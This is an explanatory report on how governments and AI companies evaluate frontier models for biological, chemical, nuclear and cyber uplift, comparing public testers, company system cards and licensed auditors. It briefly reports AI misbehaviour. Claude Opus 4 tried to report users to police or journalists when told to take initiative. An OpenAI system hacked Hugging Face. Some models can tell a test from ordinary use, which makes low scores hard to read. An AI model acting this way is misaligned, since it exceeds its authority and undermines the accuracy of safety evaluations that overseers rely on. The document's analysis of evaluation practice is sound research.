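# Government capacity to evaluate catastrophic dual-use risks from AI, and how to rebuild it

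## What it takes to judge whether an AI model could help cause a catastrophe

Since 2023 governments have set up offices to test whether advanced AI models could help with attacks that use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or that break into computer systems. The American office, CAISI, is a testing centre in the Commerce Department. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and has been called CAISSI since 2026. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, was renamed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task.

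An official in such an office has to judge whether a model makes a mass-casualty attack materially more likely and what, if anything, should be done about it. The response could range from doing nothing, to strengthening filters or limiting access to a short list of approved customers, to keeping the model off the market.

The question is hard partly because the technology is dual-use, that is, useful for beneficial and harmful ends alike. Advice on why a virus culture died serves a vaccine maker and a weapon maker equally well. Officials worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and what they want to know about them is the uplift: how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools that person already has. The comparison does a lot of work in that definition. A model that recites a textbook gives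 no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. (Researchers also use the word for gains that nobody minds, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out; whether uplift is good or bad depends on who gets it.)

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals, filters on questions and answers, and checks on who holds an account. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Bad elicitation is easy to miss because it produces the same low score as a weak model would.

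### Five things a sound judgment needs

In April 2026 more than 100 people from universities, national laboratories, governments and AI companies met at Asilomar in California to discuss AI and weapons. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that AI companies may be the first to recognise a new capability, but experts on weapons and conflict are needed to judge when it becomes a concrete security risk. The problem is roughly that the knowledge for a sound judgment exists but is spread across different organisations.

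Judging whether an AI model could help cause a catastrophe first requires expertise in weapons or hacking, because someone has to read a plan that the model helped to write and say which step would fail. Defence laboratories and security agencies have long employed such people, and so does the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) complains that the OPCW has no power to make an AI company show it anything. AI companies have begun to hire people with similar expertise. Sofi describes an Anthropic advertisement for a policy manager on chemical weapons and high-yield explosives that asked for at least five years of experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence. How much expertise government has lost in the meantime is disputed.

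Testing models is a separate skill. It involves designing the task, choosing the control group, giving the model the right software tools, and checking whether a poor result reflects the model's real ability. That check has become harder now that some models can tell a test from ordinary use. AI companies are good at testing and keep inventing new tests as the old ones become too easy. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reviews OpenAI's November 2026 documentation for GPT-6.2, which includes a test built on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model estimates the probability that each experiment supported its hypothesis. Another test measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. Non-profit and commercial evaluators also have this skill, as does UK AISI, whose chemical and biological team includes machine-learning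 researchers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and policy specialists, according to the AI Security Institute's 2026 job notice, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*.

Outside testers also need access. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than any available to the public. They also know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up in development and how it did on internal tests, and much of that stays private (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The report is a research synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, and makes no policy recommendations. Outside testers want to examine a model before its release, because a problem found later can only be fixed after the public already has the model. They also want a version without safeguards. The public version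 may refuse a dangerous question, and a refusal doesn't show what an attacker could get by tricking or removing the safeguards.

An office's computing power and secure facilities determine which tests it can run. A serious test may need many long runs of a large model. Classified questions need cleared staff and secure rooms, and tests of hands-on skill need a laboratory. Governments own many such facilities. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a study in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done laboratory biology attempted a harmless bench task, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. UK AISI's job notice offers "ample compute" and makes employment conditional on Developed Vetting, one of the higher British security clearances.

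Finally, testers need intelligence about real attackers, because what they should test depends on who might attack. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes four types of attacker. Lone actors gain mostly information and troubleshooting help from AI, and remain short of skill. Organised groups can pool people and equipment to turn the same information into an operation. Insiders bypass the checks that safeguards depend on. States gain less in relative terms because they start from a high base, but with their specialist staff and advanced laboratories, even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. Information about which attackers are active, and what they lack, is largely secret.

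Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that companies lack the classified intelligence needed for this judgment, while governments lack the data on suspicious users. The companies' data is considerable. In September 2026 Anthropic published five worrying cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for biology, and Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that the company blocked them voluntarily. Outsiders would have had little chance of learning about these cases if Anthropic had not published them.

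| What the judgment needs | AI companies | Governments | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons or hacking expertise | Growing, through hiring; strong in cyber | Deepest in nuclear and chemical weapons | Strong in biology and cyber |
| Skill in testing models | Strong | Strong in a few offices, thin elsewhere | Strong in a handful of groups |
| Access to the model | Complete | By agreement or by law | Mostly the public version |
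| Computing power and secure facilities | Vast computing power, few classified sites | Classified sites and laboratories, less computing power | Little of either |
| Intelligence about attackers | Records of their own users | Classified reporting on states and groups | Public reports |

The table is a rough guide, and some cases don't fit it. But no column is full, so people can disagree in good faith about who should judge the models.

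### How the domains differ

The expertise needed depends on the weapon. Knowledge of nuclear weapon design is largely secret, so only people with security clearances can write a rigorous test or grade the answers. A company working alone could not tell correct answers from plausible but wrong ones. Bengio and colleagues devote one chapter to biological and chemical weapons and another to cyberattacks, but none to nuclear weapons.

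In biology, by contrast, most of the relevant knowledge is in journals that anyone can read, and academic virologists can write hard questions without a clearance. To make a weapon, a reader would still need materials, equipment and laboratory practice. Testing those is difficult because a realistic trial might breach the Biological Weapons Convention or national law, or produce a result too dangerous to publish. Researchers instead use what Bengio and colleagues call "benign proxy tasks", which are harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones. Whoever interprets the results has to judge how close the resemblance is.

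Chemical weapons raise the same legal problem but need their own tests. Hersman and Nelson point out that making and using a nerve agent involves entirely different technical steps from making a virus, so a reassuring result on pandemics is a poor guide to chemical risk. They think the field is fixated on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". Their article is an opinion piece, but the International AI Safety Report supports part of it, finding that chemical evaluations have had less attention than biological ones.

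Cyber ability is the easiest to test directly. An evaluator can build an isolated network, plant a weakness in it and see whether the model breaks in. This requires no proxy task or human volunteer, because the model can carry out the attack itself. Herzog and colleagues recount that Anthropic restricted public access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could discover and exploit unknown software flaws. Cyber scores can still be too high if the model saw the test material in training, or too low if evaluators fail to draw out its full ability. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outside teams, by adding software tools to a model, got more hacking ability out of it than pre-release tests had measured.

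In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon staff and outside specialists asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Some planned with a search engine, some used a model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. This design separates help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some model-assisted plans were rated equal to expert instruction, but the team could confirm material uplift only in the radiological domain, which covers devices that spread radioactive contamination. The nuclear exercise covered acquiring and moving material but not producing it, which is the stage that involves secret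 information.

### A biological example from start to finish

Suppose the official worries that a person with no laboratory training will try to build a dangerous virus from a published genetic sequence, using a frontier model as a tutor. This threat scenario includes an actor, a goal and a baseline, which here is the same person with the internet but no AI.

A knowledge test is the easiest place to start. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions about what goes wrong in virology experiments. As long as models scored below experts, a developer could use the scores to argue that the danger was remote. A score above the experts removes that argument, but it does not establish the danger, because making a virus takes more than answering questions.

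So the next step is to compare how people perform with and without the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices work on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert score. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting as much out of them as they could have. The design has weaknesses, because ten of the participants did most of the written tasks and alternated between the two conditions in a fixed pattern instead of a random one. Still, an effect that large on computer-based tasks is hard to dismiss.

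AI gave novices little or no advantage in a randomized trial of laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 novices to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks that model building a virus from its sequence, with a harmless virus standing in. They got goals but no instructions, and assessors did not know who had used AI. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77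 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Those figures do not prove that AI is no help, though an official could easily misread them that way. The margin of error on the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's 6.6% is the true baseline, the data are consistent with AI lowering success to below 2% or raising it to about 17%. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other measures suggested that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most visibly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance), and tended to get further through each procedure. Using a statistical model fitted afterwards to the pooled results, the team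 estimated the effect on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues conclude that the benefit was modest, and warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

Experts then have to interpret the number, and they have not agreed on what it means. A trial co-author, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), considered the result informative because it surprised most specialists and forecasters, led some of them to lower their estimates of the risk, and provided a baseline for what novices can do unaided, which people had argued about for years. Many took it as confirmation that "tacit knowledge", know-how that comes only from practice, protects the public.

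That reading has held up less well. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. In the original count for the DNA assembly task, 56 people in the AI group asked for the right materials and only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most lacked the manual skill. But only 29 had used the right materials with the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 12 in 29, or 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41% may overstate how well novices do with a workable plan, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Even so, part of the apparent skill barrier came from the quality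 of the models, which has since improved. More than half of the trial's control group also learned to grow cells with no AI and no teacher, which further suggests that skill is a smaller barrier than it seemed. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also written for SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

What is left is the decision. The added danger from a model is roughly a product:

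added harm ≈ people who try × change in their chance of success × harm if they succeed

The trial bears on only part of the middle term, since the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find. Estimating how many people try is a matter for intelligence agencies, and the harm depends on the pathogen and on public health. An official who had the trial's results in early 2026 could reasonably have said that mid-2025 models gave no cause for emergency measures, but that the trial provided little evidence about the models then on sale. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

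To address the timing problem, the METR author proposes running such trials about twice a year, using them to check the quicker tests that accompany each release, and having safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed. This plan assumes that a company can withdraw a model after release, or at least restrict it further. A company can add filters to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall or restrict copies of a model once it has published the weights, the files that anyone can download and run.

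### "We cannot rule it out"

Bengio and colleagues describe three cases from 2025 in which companies had to decide on this sort of evidence. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability, its label for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. It applied the matching safeguards as a "precautionary approach" while saying it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level than any of its earlier models. The company's tests had not shown that the model had crossed its capability threshold, but the company could not rule out that further tests would. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk.

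Each of the three could no longer show that its level of uplift was safe, though none had measured a dangerous level. Anthropic also had some positive evidence, because novices with the model did notably better in its own trials at planning how to acquire a bioweapon. Zhang and colleagues say this contributed to the stricter level, but also that trials of this kind had used only about eight to ten people. Statistics can't determine how much weight to give such small trials. That depends on how bad one thinks it would be to miss a danger that could lead to a pandemic, compared with needlessly imposing a filter that inconveniences some biologists, and on who bears the consequences. A false alarm loses the company customers, while most of the harm from a missed danger falls on other people.

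Setting the criteria before an evaluation keeps evaluators from changing them after seeing the results. Gupta and colleagues defined a non-expert in advance, limited the exercise to attacks that could cause at least 100 casualties, and required an improvement that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. The 100-casualty threshold and the decision to study beginners rather than trained chemists were still judgment calls.

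The same thin evidence can also be used to reassure. In November 2026 the developer of a model called Beam reported a test in which ten people used Beam and ten used a rival, Kimi K3 Max Reasoning, to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus in five hours. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the study is not statistically significant, but concludes from it that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The design does not support this conclusion, because both groups had a model and there was no comparison group with only the internet. Ten people are also too few to reliably detect a rare success. If a model enabled one novice in twenty to produce a workable plan, a group of ten would contain no such person about six times in ten. Two people earned all of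 the Kimi group's points, and the developer cites a "significant outlier" as a reason for caution about the averages. An evaluator concerned with rare, capable attackers would need much more detail about that outlier.

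## The case for testing by government's own experts

An official who can't tell that the Beam study had no internet-only group, or why that invalidates its conclusion, has to take the developer's word or disregard it. People who want governments to employ their own testers worry about officials being in this position. They discuss who gets hurt, how an uninformed government is likely to act, and the quality of the rules it writes.

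### Why a company's word is not enough

If someone uses a model to start an epidemic, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers. The developer would lose business and face lawsuits, but it can't lose more than it owns, and a bad epidemic would cost far more than that. So even a conscientious company has less reason to prevent the attack than the public has. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls this "a public problem in private hands". It points out that the leading American developers' safety frameworks are voluntary, and that following them costs more as models become more capable. Google, for instance, agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report what its systems could do. It then launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without the documentation, published a brief version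 three weeks later, and took more than a month to provide a fuller safety evaluation.

A late document is a fairly minor offence, and companies have sometimes done better than this argument predicts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards in 2025 even though the evidence was inconclusive. Harm to the public is a reason to give the public a say in the decision, but showing that civil servants should run the tests requires a further argument.

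The stronger reason for government to have its own testers is that without them it cannot check a company's claims. If ministers believe a company that says its new model is safe to sell, the company has in effect made the decision. If they don't, they cannot tell which part of the model is dangerous, so they are left with crude remedies such as a ban or an indefinite delay. For 18 days in June 2026, two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributes this to the US government and not to any technical or business cause. A shutdown can be right, and a government with excellent testers might still order one. But testers could also tell it whether a narrower measure would be enough, such as a filter on one kind of question, and when it could safely lift the restriction.

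Egan and colleagues also fear a public overreaction like the one against nuclear power. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, but after it and the Chernobyl disaster, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. Fear was only part of the cause, since rising costs had already cut reactor orders before 1979. Egan and colleagues think one serious AI incident could stall AI in the same way if nobody trusted the government to have been watching.

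Companies also lack knowledge that governments have. Since early 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for American warheads, to assess whether its models create nuclear risks. Even a company with the necessary knowledge may have reasons not to test thoroughly. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that Claude Opus 4, when told to take initiative, often tried to report serious misconduct by users to the police or journalists. The company was criticised for this, although later tests found similar behaviour in several rival models whose developers had not disclosed it. Egan and colleagues also cite a report that lawyers advised one developer against working with the government on weapons assessments, because the results might create legal liability. A public team that ran the same tests on every model would at least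 remove the advantage of not disclosing such behaviour.

Finally, rules written without technical knowledge tend to be too weak or too blunt. Dean Ball, who went on to work in the White House science office, explains the first problem in *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an early 2025 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He imagines a hospital's technology chief who wants to buy an AI system for health records. The state regulator's guidance amounts to telling the hospital to do a good job and write a report about it, because the regulator doesn't know what a good job would be either. The hospital can't tell when it has complied, so it writes longer reports. Ball cites an estimate that compliance of this kind in Europe adds 5–17% to what companies spend on AI. His remedy is to develop tests, so that rules can require specific results on them.

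As an example of a blunt rule, Egan and colleagues cite the pause on training models larger than GPT-4 that more than 1,000 technology leaders called for in a 2023 open letter. A limit based on size would have stopped useful and dangerous models alike. They also blame European regulation for the fall in Europe's share of the world's notable AI models, from just under a fifth in 2021 to 5.2% in 2024. That is weak evidence against the AI Act in particular, which only came into force in August 2024. A rule can only be as precise as the test behind it, and even the long laboratory trial with novices couldn't distinguish no effect from a doubling.

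### The CNAS plan

Egan and colleagues want the federal government to build three capacities, and make nine recommendations for doing so.

| Capacity | What it means | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Detecting new AI capabilities and understanding their implications | Make CAISI the lead agency on AI risks and fund it properly; improve the flow of information from developers, with protection for whistleblowers and a plan for compulsory testing if voluntary testing fails |
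| Policy agility | Changing rules quickly when a risk appears | Set up a national-security working group on AI; prepare contingency plans; report regularly to Congress; align policy with allies |
| Incident response | Containing an AI-related incident and learning from it | Connect agencies, companies and infrastructure operators in advance; review incidents afterwards; work with other countries, including adversaries |

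The capacities are meant to support each other. Suppose CAISI found, a month before a launch, that a model could guide a beginner through most of the work of building a virus. Under the CNAS plan, the finding would go to a working group led by the White House science office and the National Security Council. The group would already have a playbook listing the legal powers that applied and the decision-makers to tell. Health agencies could start on countermeasures, and if an attack came anyway, the people handling it would have practised together. Officials would know to use the playbook only because of the test, and having it ready could spare them a delay while lawyers worked out what the government was allowed to do.

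Speed matters because AI models can improve substantially in the two to three years that ordinary rulemaking takes. Egan and colleagues note that during the 180 days the Trump administration took to write its AI strategy in 2025, the length of the software tasks that models could complete nearly tripled.

The proposed budget for CAISI is $59.2 million a year, compared with the $10–20 million it received in the 2025 financial year. The proposed amount is about 0.05 per cent of American private investment in AI in 2024.

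Access looks like the weakest part of the plan. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with CAISI in 2024 and have regularly given it early access to their main models. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 and xAI's for Grok 4 did not mention sharing information with the government. Egan and colleagues would keep the voluntary system for now and have officials work out in advance how to make testing compulsory. One option is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports from AI developers, and critics objected that he had stretched a wartime power to cover peacetime regulation. The act's main authorities lapsed in September 2025 and Congress had not renewed them when the CNAS report came out, so a fallback plan based on the act would need more work.

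### What the AI Action Plan asks of CAISI

The CNAS proposals build on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which put CAISI in charge of much of the government's technical work on AI. CAISI's central task is to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, including help with weapons and cyberattacks. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI is to do this in partnership with the developers. The centre also has to examine the risks of using models from hostile countries. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that for Chinese models this includes testing for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

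Several of the other tasks have little to do with weapons. CAISI is to help develop security standards for AI data centres, add AI to the standards and practices of incident-response teams, and join the Pentagon's research agency and the National Science Foundation in a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. Under the plan, agencies are also to recruit leading AI researchers and invite academics to test and evaluate AI systems. CAISI is a small office for this much work, and the 2026 budget proposals included no increase for it.

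The plan gave CAISI no power to issue regulations, though Steptoe's lawyers expect that CAISI's findings could prompt agencies with that power to act. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on evaluations but warned that its value would depend on the orders and agency decisions that followed. Egan and colleagues see a larger gap in the plan, which they say improves the flow of information but doesn't provide for quick policy changes when a model turns out to be dangerous.

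CAISI did begin this work. In September 2025 it published a comparison of leading American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found the Chinese models more expensive to use and easier to manipulate with certain attacks. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can test them without the company's permission. Enkrypt AI, a private security firm, had reported safety weaknesses in DeepSeek's R1 model months earlier. For models that anyone can download, the case for government testers has to rest on their knowledge of weapons and attackers, since others can run the ordinary safety tests.

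### Is Washington weakening its own capacity?

The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (29 October 2026) argues that collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise, starting now. "Rebuilding" implies that the United States had this capacity and is losing it, which is a more serious charge than the CNAS complaint that government has yet to catch up.

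The commentary is tagged with the name of Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction under President Biden. In 2024 that office sent the president a report on AI and weapons. According to GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, the report recommended agreement across agencies, new guidelines for sensitive scientific data, and legal protection for people who report vulnerabilities to the government. Such protection would help with the legal fears that Egan and colleagues describe.

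Public expertise can disappear quickly. Ball recounts that on the first day of the second Trump administration, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing "probationary" employees, a category that covers most recent hires. Almost everyone at CAISI, then barely a year old, was probationary. The office later amended the memo and the threat passed, but a general cost-cutting measure had nearly closed the country's main AI testing body, apparently without anyone deciding to. Congress has also cut public expertise on purpose. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* recalls the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress non-partisan technical advice from 1972 until Congress defunded it in 1995.

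### Support from both parties

Support for public testing is unusually broad. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, says in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that only the federal government can and should comprehensively assess AI systems for capabilities that matter to national security. It wants Congress to establish CAISI in law and give it more money. Ball, a frequent critic of Biden-era AI policy, considers the measurement of catastrophic risk "obviously a government function" and favoured raising CAISI's budget. *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), from Brookings, a think tank usually placed at the centre or centre-left, also calls for a permanent agency with well-paid, non-partisan experts. It backs legislation promised by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California.

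In *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, the free-market think tank R Street approves of the plan's emphasis on evaluating frontier models. A hearing charter from the Republican-led House Science Committee (2026) notes that the plan matches many recommendations, including those on AI evaluations, in an earlier House report that the Democrat Ted Lieu helped to lead. White House officials once mocked the idea of government review before a model's release, but the administration later quietly revived it, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

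These supporters want the same office for different reasons. The America First Policy Institute hopes that officials who can see where AI is heading will remove obstacles sooner, including regulations, and it wants a law partly to stop a future administration from imposing diversity programmes on CAISI. Brookings wants testing to reward trustworthy products, and dismisses fears of runaway AI as a distraction. CAISI's lack of regulatory powers removed most of Ball's worries about it, and Brookings also describes a voluntary institution. So they agree about measuring, but some of that agreement would probably disappear if the office could also forbid a release.

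### Crash tests and nuclear laboratories

Advocates often compare AI testing with the crash testing of cars. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, but a government agency also buys cars, crashes them and publishes star ratings so that buyers can compare them. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already does something similar for face-recognition AI. Since 2017 it has ranked the algorithms that developers send it by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and races. Brookings wants the same service for frontier models.

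One idea from car crash testing applies well to AI: a common test run by someone with no commercial stake in the result. It lets officials compare models whose developers have each chosen their own tests. Much of the rest of the crash-testing approach does not transfer. The car agency can buy its samples from a dealer, but an AI tester needs the model before it goes on sale and without its safeguards, and only the developer can provide that. Crash ratings also work because car buyers are themselves at risk in a crash. The customer for an AI model is rarely the person a weapon would kill, and a public ranking of models by their usefulness for making nerve agents would mostly interest people who want to make them. Finally, a car stays the same between the test and the sale, while developers keep adding tools to their models.

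Egan and colleagues prefer a comparison with aviation. Before 1958, several civilian agencies and the military shared oversight of American aviation, and did it badly. A single regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then increased public confidence and helped the industry grow. This comparison is closer in one respect, because the FAA approves an aircraft before it carries passengers. But unlike CAISI, the FAA can also refuse approval. As Egan and colleagues admit, aircraft have a narrow purpose and fail in obvious ways, while the risks of AI are more varied and more speculative.

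The government's nuclear laboratories seem a better example to follow for testing whether AI can help people build weapons. They combine scientific skill with secrecy and public control, and their staff can tell whether an AI model's answer about a bomb is wrong. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, made roughly this point in July 2025 when he said the Energy Department could supply the experts to run such tests.

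But the laboratories understood nuclear weapons because they had designed them. The state paid for the research, owned the factories and controlled the material. Private companies built AI, and the state came to it late. Egan and colleagues estimate that the United States has 74.4% of the world's AI computing power and that private companies own almost 94% of that share. The laboratories' physicists can grade a model's answers about weapons, but they are not experts on the software, so they need people from elsewhere who know how to get the best answers out of it. One CNAS proposal is to find some of these people through the 44 federally funded research centres, which are run by outside organisations with privileged access to government data.

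### Would a small public team always be behind?

The obvious objection is that no public team can keep up with the developers. Egan and colleagues themselves report that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft expected to spend as much as $320 billion on AI in 2025. Testing a frontier model takes the same skills as building one, and building pays better. A developer may also be selling its next model before a government team has understood the current one.

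Testing a frontier model is a smaller job than building one. CAISI can find out whether a model can explain a virus protocol without training one itself. As early as November 2024, it published a pre-release evaluation of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that publicly known tricks could get past the model's safeguards. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since said that work with CAISI and its British counterpart exposed weaknesses in their defences.

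Testing a frontier model is also useful after it has gone on sale, because cheaper and downloadable models tend to gain the same dangerous abilities soon afterwards. The results therefore give some warning of what many more people will be able to do later, which may leave time to strengthen hospitals or protect power grids.

The America First Policy Institute goes further, arguing that a small team of informed analysts could have predicted many of the trends now shaping AI, such as the steep rise in its demand for electricity. This is plausible, but electricity demand is easier to predict than a dangerous capability. Analysts could have projected it years ahead from trends in computing, whereas a model's ability to troubleshoot a failed virus culture may stay hidden until someone tests for it with the right questions and tools.

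The objection is strongest when the government has to decide whether a particular model should be released. In December 2024, CAISI published its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1 thirteen days after OpenAI released the full version. OpenAI may well have seen the results earlier, but outsiders learned of them only after the model was in use. More staff would not have fixed this without earlier access or a later launch, which CAISI could request but not require.

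## The case for testing by the companies and licensed auditors

The simplest reason for leaving most testing to the companies is that their testers can examine a model during training. OpenAI's testers could do this with o1 without asking anyone for access. A government team sees, at best, a nearly finished model shortly before launch. Company testers can compare versions made months apart, notice when a dangerous skill first appears, and tell the engineers while there is still time to change the training data.

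A company can also hold back its own models over safety concerns, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it halted the rollout of a new one (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". The halted rollout is better evidence of restraint than his statement, because he had good reason to sound responsible that week.

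The companies' staff know how to get the best out of their models, and they have far more computing power than any public testing office. After release, they can also see from user records what people ask a model to do, whereas testers before release have to guess what an attacker might ask. Anthropic could spot its five worrying biology cases in those records and block the users without waiting for a court. A government would need a legal basis to read the same conversations, and many law-abiding customers would object.

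Government also moves slowly. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that a federal licence to share sensitive weapons information with a foreign colleague can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their evaluations within weeks. CAISI had no permanent director in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A company is unlikely to delay a launch for such an office unless the law requires it to.

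Supporters of private testing also argue that lawsuits and reputation give companies reasons to test well. Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 share prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which one of its AI systems hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes both and calls litigation a growing business risk. This pressure probably works best on harms that are fairly common and have an obvious victim, such as a break-in at another company, and worst on an epidemic, because investigators might never trace the attacker's chats. Anthropic also says in its prospectus that it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots, so even a careful company can't work out what a mistake would cost it.

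### From risk threshold to system card

Developers publish system cards alongside major models to describe the models' abilities, risks and safeguards. A recent example is OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2. The process behind a card has roughly four stages.

The company first sets a threshold and the safeguards it must have ready before releasing a model that reaches it. OpenAI's main threshold is "High," which it applied to two models in 2025. In biology and chemistry, "High" means roughly that the model could help a novice make a known weapon.

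Testers then look for signs that the model has reached the threshold. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the main methods, drawing on Anthropic's account of its own work. Testers ask the model short questions about weapons knowledge, hold long conversations with it to see whether it makes an attacker more skilful, and give it multi-step projects to complete largely alone. They use harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Companies also bring in outside testers, including Deloitte, the smaller firm Nemesys Insights and UK AISI.

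The tests in the GPT-6.2 card go beyond textbook knowledge. Tests of that knowledge stopped being informative once models could outscore virologists. One test in the card uses unpublished experiments, which a model can't have memorised. Another simulates a laboratory workflow in which one early mistake may ruin every later step.

Next the company compares the results with the threshold and decides on safeguards. At this stage it must choose how to treat unclear evidence, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-Thinking. Testers attack the safeguards and record how easily they can get past them, engineers fix what they can, and the testers try again. Finally the company writes the card.

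The card lets outside specialists see which tests the company ran and criticise them. But the company also set the threshold, chose the tests, graded the answers and decided how much to publish. It can make each of those decisions honestly and still favour release every time, because a delay hurts the company immediately, while the danger is uncertain.

### What a licensed auditor would do

An independent verification organisation is a private auditor, licensed by government, that checks a company's models or safety claims. Testing would stay in private hands, but part of it would move outside the developer. The most developed American version is in the draft Great American AI Act, written by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains how it would work.

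The draft would move CAISI out of NIST, the standards agency, but keep it in the Commerce Department. It would also authorise $100 million for the centre. CAISI would license auditors and oversee them. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor to examine their models and recommend changes, but they would not have to make those changes.

Suppose an auditor found that a new model's filters missed one class of questions about nerve agents, and advised a month's delay. The developer could ignore the advice and launch the next day without breaking this part of the law. Licensing would give CAISI power over the auditor but no equivalent power over the developer.

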